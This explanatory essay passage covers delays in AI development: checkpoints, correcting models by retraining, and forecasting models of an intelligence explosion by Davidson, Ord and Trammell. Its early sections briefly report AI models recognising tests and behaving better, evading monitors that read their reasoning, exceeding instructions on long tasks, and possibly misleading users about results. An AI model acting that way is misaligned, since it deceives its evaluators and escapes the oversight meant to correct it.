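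Checkpoints are less useful for finding faults that appear late. A partly trained model may be unable to complete an eight-hour task, so testers cannot see whether it would mislead its users about the result. Further training can also introduce faults that were absent after pre-training. A company has to keep testing until training ends to catch these faults.

Correcting a model by further training is much quicker than a respin, because it keeps almost everything the model has already learned. It is also less restricted than a metal-only respin, since training can adjust any of the parameters. But it generally keeps the model's size and architecture, and it may not make up for large gaps in the pre-training data. If the problem lies in any of these, the company may need a new run.

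Confirming that a correction worked is also harder with a model than with a chip. When Intel cut off the voltage to the faulty transistor in Cougar Point, its engineers knew why the fault would not return. Training a model on examples of honest reports may make it honest in general, or only in situations similar to the examples. It can also make other behavior worse. According to the system card, the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem.

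Companies can also learn a lot from small runs. The average error in predicting text falls quite regularly as compute grows, so researchers can train several small models, plot the results and extend the curve. Three runs with a hundredth, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute planned for the large run would together use about 1.1% as much. On the same chips, they would take a little over a day in total, while the large run would take 116 days. Chip designers use simulation for this purpose, but simulations run far slower than the real chip.

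But the average error predicts a model's abilities only roughly and its behavior poorly. Small models cannot carry out the long, independent tasks that GPT-6.1 Astra was built for, so experiments on them could hardly have shown whether Astra would exceed its instructions during such tasks. OpenAI had planned a release date before test results led it to cancel the model, which suggests that it had not foreseen from earlier experiments how serious the problem would be.

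A processor gives the same results in a laboratory as in a data centre under the same conditions, but a finished AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, since a model that recognises more tests could get the same score while behaving worse in ordinary use. OpenAI would then need more realistic tests, which often take longer to run.

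But once a model passes, the company can copy it to thousands of servers within hours. OpenAI expects to wait until 2027 for large numbers of Jalapeño chips. A new model needs no production phase if the company already has enough chips to run it.

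## How delays change forecasts of AI improving AI: three models

AI companies already use their AIs to help build the next ones. If each new AI is better at this work, so that its successor arrives sooner, years of progress could fit into months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Forecasters have mostly focused on how much research a better AI can do, but a company also needs time to turn that research into a new AI or chip. Three recent models of the process show how much this delay can matter.

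### Three loops with different delays

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways for AI to improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips. The table gives the estimates from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Forethought calls these estimates very rough.

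| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousand-fold |

Slower loops have a better chance of accelerating. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so any improvement in the robots speeds up growth. In software, each new idea is harder to find than the last, which may cancel out the benefit of more AI researchers. The percentages don't account for regulation and other limits people might impose.

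Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies know their own workflows best. Even if AI automated chip research at the same time, software would improve several times before the first new chips arrived. In the 29-month example, a chip would still take nine months with instant design and no respin, long enough for three training runs of three months each.

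In one scenario Forethought considers plausible, software improves rapidly until the burst fades after roughly a thousand-fold improvement, and slower growth follows as better chips and new factories arrive. In another, progress in software and chip technology can't accelerate without more factories. Because of the long delays, progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace, but it eventually becomes extremely fast.

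### Davidson's model: training a new AI each time

The usual model of the software loop has no delay. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens once AI can do all AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the simplest version, each discovery immediately makes the researchers more productive.

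In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson added the missing step. He measures acceleration by how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. His central estimate without retraining is five doublings, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

Suppose the first five doublings take 10 months, the next five take five months, the five after that take two and a half, and so on. The total never exceeds 20 months, however many doublings follow, so software would become infinitely efficient by then. Davidson doesn't expect this to happen, because progress would reach some other limit first, but the 20 months are a convenient measure of how quickly the explosion unfolds.

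If the company also has to train a new model each time, it must halve both the research time and the training time to double its overall pace. The first five software doublings halve the research time. The company uses a sixth to train an equally good model with half the computation, and so in half the time, instead of training a better model as it normally would. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

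Retraining affects extreme forecasts more. If the company needed only one software doubling to double the pace of research, having to shorten its training runs as well would raise that to two.

Davidson got a much longer delay from a spreadsheet simulation. It starts just after a company has spent 100 days training an AI that can do all AI research, with algorithms improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The company uses half of its chips for research and half for further training. In a second version, improvements need no training, so all the chips go to research. The table shows how long software takes to become infinitely efficient in each version, and its third column shows the result if the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100.

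| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the spreadsheet, with a 100-day first run, retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first calculation. The results differ because in the first calculation, the company gradually shortens its training runs as research speeds up before the explosion. By the time research is ten times as fast, a run that once took 100 days takes about 10. In the spreadsheet, research is already ten times as fast when the explosion begins, but training still takes 100 days.

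That long first run is hard to improve on quickly, because half the chips would need 200 days to repeat it with the original methods. Even with better methods and extra training combined, the model's effective training is only about 60% above its starting level after 60 days, and 2.5 times that level after 100 days. A 30-day first run is easier to surpass, so the explosion takes 10 months instead of 16.

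Which of the two results applies depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic figures on the share of its research and development work that AI did under only broad human supervision. That share grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which is very fast but would still give a company time to plan shorter runs.

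Part of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from dividing the chips. The version without retraining has twice as much computing power for research, and losing half of it could by itself stretch five months to about ten. This slowdown is real, but more chips would remove it, which isn't true of a serial delay. In the simulation, the company can also keep adding to the original model's training, so starting from scratch each time could take longer. But the simulation leaves out improvements to a finished model, such as better tools, which can take effect without a new run.

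Davidson notes that retraining could slow the explosion much more if training can't be divided among enough chips. In the 116-day run described earlier, each step took 16 seconds of calculation and four of communication. A method that needs half as many steps would halve the run, but one that halves the calculation in each step would shorten it only to about 70 days. Halving the run by reducing calculation alone would require making the calculation 2.7 times as efficient, which takes 1.4 doublings of efficiency instead of one. Halving the run again would take another 2.6 doublings. After that, no further halving is possible unless communication also gets faster.

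### Ord's model: the generation time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord centres his model on a delay he calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. For a loop that improves pre-training, this is the time from one model to the successor it helped to build.

When AI research improves AI, each step can last months, and a smooth curve can then be a badly wrong description of progress. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also has a generation time. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps short enough for a smooth curve to describe well.

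Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If improvements take effect continuously, capability after t turns is 1 / (1 − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1. If each improvement has to wait until the end of a turn, capability after one turn is only 2. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five turns, 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of turns.

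Ord asks when a loop with such delays could still reach infinity in a finite time, which he calls a singularity. Let Aₙ be capability after n turns and Tₙ the duration of turn n. His theorem says that capability has a singularity if and only if infinitely many turns fit into a finite time and the gains from those turns add up to infinity. In symbols:

ΣTₙ < ∞ and Σ(Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ) = ∞

The first requirement, the Zeno condition, is that generation time approaches zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. It is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generations lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year. Shrinking alone is not enough, because the total for generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

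If turns shorten too slowly, even larger improvements can't make capability infinite in a finite time. Ord gives an example in which turn n lasts 1/n and each turn multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current value. Capability grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In his other example, turn n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability becomes infinite in a finite time, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

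Any minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If each generation takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into ten years, and 40 finite gains add up to a finite total. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may multiply capability by more than the last one did.

An observer who tracked only doubling times could miss that a fixed delay keeps capability finite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and capability grows by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256 in successive generations. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days over the year, and will approach zero if the pattern continues. Capability will still never become infinite, because each generation takes three months.

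In an older model, from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In the model, computers become infinitely fast after four years. But if each new generation of chips takes at least nine months, the doublings come after 24, 36 and 45 months, and then every nine months. After four years, computers are only eight times as fast as at the start.

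Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time. A successor to EUV lithography might take decades to design, better pre-training takes months, and an AI agent may be able to improve the software around its own model in seconds. But that software is only a small part of the system, and the agent would probably run out of improvements to make unless the model itself got better.

He therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly happen in several phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, each turn gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a higher rate, provided each turn still multiplies capability by the same amount. Eventually AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

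Progress could still be fast and dangerous even if growth can't become infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, even if research never sped up again.

### Four turns or twelve

Over three years, a loop that takes nine months turns four times, and one that takes three months turns 12 times. If each turn multiplies capability by G, the total gain over a time t is

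gain = G^(t / T)

where T is the generation time and t is a whole number of turns. The last row of the next table shows a loop that starts at three months and gets 10% shorter with every turn until it reaches a floor of one month.

| Generation time | Turns in three years | Gain from each turn | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4 | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 3 months | 12 | 2-fold | 4,096-fold |
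| 9 months | 4 | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months, shrinking to 1 | 26 | 2-fold | 67 million-fold |

The slow loop needs an eightfold gain from each turn to match the fast one, because the fast loop doubles capability three times in nine months. A company that trains a new model every nine months can collect three times as many improvements before each run, so the two companies could end up level if research continued at the same pace in both. But researchers in the slow company work with an older AI most of the time. Just before the slow company's first turn ends, it still has its original model, while the fast company has one four times as capable.

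Without its one-month floor, the loop in the last row would satisfy the Zeno condition. Infinitely many turns would fit into 30 months, and capability would become infinite before the three years ended. Even with the floor, the gain is more than 16,000 times that of a constant three-month loop.

### Trammell's model: how many researchers can work at once

Ord's model leaves open how much a company can accomplish in each turn. An AI company with enough chips might run millions of AI researchers, but they would speed up progress only if they could do different useful things at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds this limit to the usual model.

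Standard growth models already allow for some duplicated work. In a typical one, each doubling of the number of researchers might make progress 40% faster, even when the numbers are far beyond any experience. With a billion times as many researchers, progress would be about 24,000 times as fast, and a year's worth would take 22 minutes. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make improvements, test them and build on the results.

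In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work, which he calls parallelisation technology. Examples include Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents and chip emulators, which let programmers start work before the first silicon arrives.

Trammell sees three possible outcomes once AI has automated research. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

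The figures in Chan and colleagues allow a rough calculation of where these outcomes begin. In their equation, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They average estimates from three areas of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They also assume that the number of effective researchers grows in proportion to A. If the number who can usefully work at once instead grows only as A^p, the exponent becomes 1.40p − 1.01.

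| p | Software doublings needed to double the pace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | The usual explosion |
| 0.85 | 5.6 | A slower explosion |
| 0.72 | Never | Steady exponential growth |

For every ten doublings in the number of AI researchers, the number who can work together usefully would have to double at least 7.2 times to keep progress accelerating. This equation is simpler than Trammell's model, but it shows that a moderate lag in parallelisation technology is enough to change the forecast.

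One reason it might fall behind is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Like training runs, experiments include steps that have to be done in sequence, and only faster chips or other new technology can shorten those steps. Another reason is that researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

The second part should be easier for AI researchers than for human ones. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies currently also tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group of people. He also points out that AI could speed up research by getting smarter, even if adding copies stopped helping.

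### Testing the limit on small models

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what size additional agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The groups need the same starting point and time limit because ideas also get harder to find as a project advances, and researchers could otherwise mistake that difficulty for poor coordination.

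He proposes NanoGPT as the problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible. AI agents already compete in it. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent about two weeks on a version that counts training steps. They made around 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

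That is an improvement of 2%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in July that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, people could have matched the agents for about $5,000. Renting the chips alone would have cost $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, though Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have been idle. The comparison is loose because human competitors need chips too, but it suggests that the agents made up for weaker ideas by running a great many experiments.

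*Does AI speed up research?*, an essay on the economics of AI research, supports Trammell's concern more directly. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's time, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, presumably because the second run found many of the same easy improvements. Later agents may do better.

Researchers could also use the contest's history to learn which discoveries had to come in sequence. In April, METR (2026) classified the speedrun records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Some competitors updated a software library or changed a setting, while one invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters. To test whether the order mattered, researchers could remove an early improvement and check whether later ones still worked. If most did, a larger team could have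 found them in parallel.

However, NanoGPT would make AI research look easier to divide than it is at the largest scale. Prime Intellect's runs used an average of only 1.4 chip-hours each, so an agent could learn from one and quickly start another, which a company can't do when a run takes months. Although the contest is a good test of how well agents coordinate, it is a poor guide to how long they have to wait for experiments.

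### Where the models disagree

Davidson and Ord both expect some limit to stop real progress before it becomes infinite, but they differ on how short a generation can get. In Davidson's first calculation, training runs keep getting shorter as software improves, while Ord expects them to reach a minimum length. The next table combines both assumptions, starting with a 90-day run and, following Davidson, halving it with every six software doublings.

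| Shortest useful training run | Software doublings before runs reach it | Total software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.5 | About 730-fold |
| 7 days | 22 | About 4.5 million-fold |
| 1 day | 39 | About 530 billion-fold |

Companies would have to train a new model in about a day to keep up this acceleration through most of the trillion-fold improvement that Forethought thinks possible. That seems doubtful for anything resembling today's training. But even a minimum training time of 30 days would allow a 730-fold improvement before the limit was reached. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, that equals six years of progress at the present pace. A minimum training time would affect how far an explosion goes much more than whether it starts.

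Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. Their calculation leaves out several possible bottlenecks, including training time. Adding Davidson's extra doubling for each halving of the training time would extend the 17 months to about 23, assuming that companies shorten their runs steadily from the start. Chan and colleagues also say that there is no direct evidence yet on how much training runs could slow progress.

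Some researchers doubt that progress would accelerate even without these delays. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that research also needs computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this could reduce the returns to extra AI researchers to about a third. Each round of improvement would then bring less than the next one requires, and progress would slow. Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he finds one credible enough to prepare for.

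In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran simulations across the range of published estimates, and 49% of the simulations produced an intelligence explosion. The result depended most on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run for a given task. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

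But Tadepalli leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, and in his equations every improvement takes effect immediately. In his model, any self-sustaining acceleration leads to infinite capability in a finite time, which Ord's theorem rules out for a loop with a minimum delay. An accurate efficiency figure would help show whether progress accelerates, but companies would also have to measure their delays to show how long the acceleration could last.

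### What companies would have to measure

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much training runs and experiments delay them, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Either set of figures would be more useful than release dates. AI models, like Nvidia's chips, can be released close together even when each takes much longer to develop than the gap between releases.

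The most informative figure would be the time from the first successful test of an idea to the day a model trained with it starts doing research. Companies should report this separately for ideas that need a new pre-training run and for those they can add to a finished model. If most of the gains come from ideas that can be added to a finished model, the length of pre-training matters much less than it does in Davidson's spreadsheet.

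Changes in these times over several years would show which of the three models fits best. In Davidson's first calculation, training runs get shorter as AI does more of the research. If runs shorten for a while and then stop getting shorter, even though training methods keep improving, that would suggest Ord's floor. Companies might also keep their runs long because they prefer a better model to one finished sooner, so they would need to test shorter runs before concluding that they had reached a physical limit. Under Trammell's limit, having many more AI researchers would add little to the progress between one model and the next.

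A few years of measurements cannot prove that a system's capability will become infinite by some finite date. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth is accelerating, but even if the pattern continued forever, its capability would be finite at every date.
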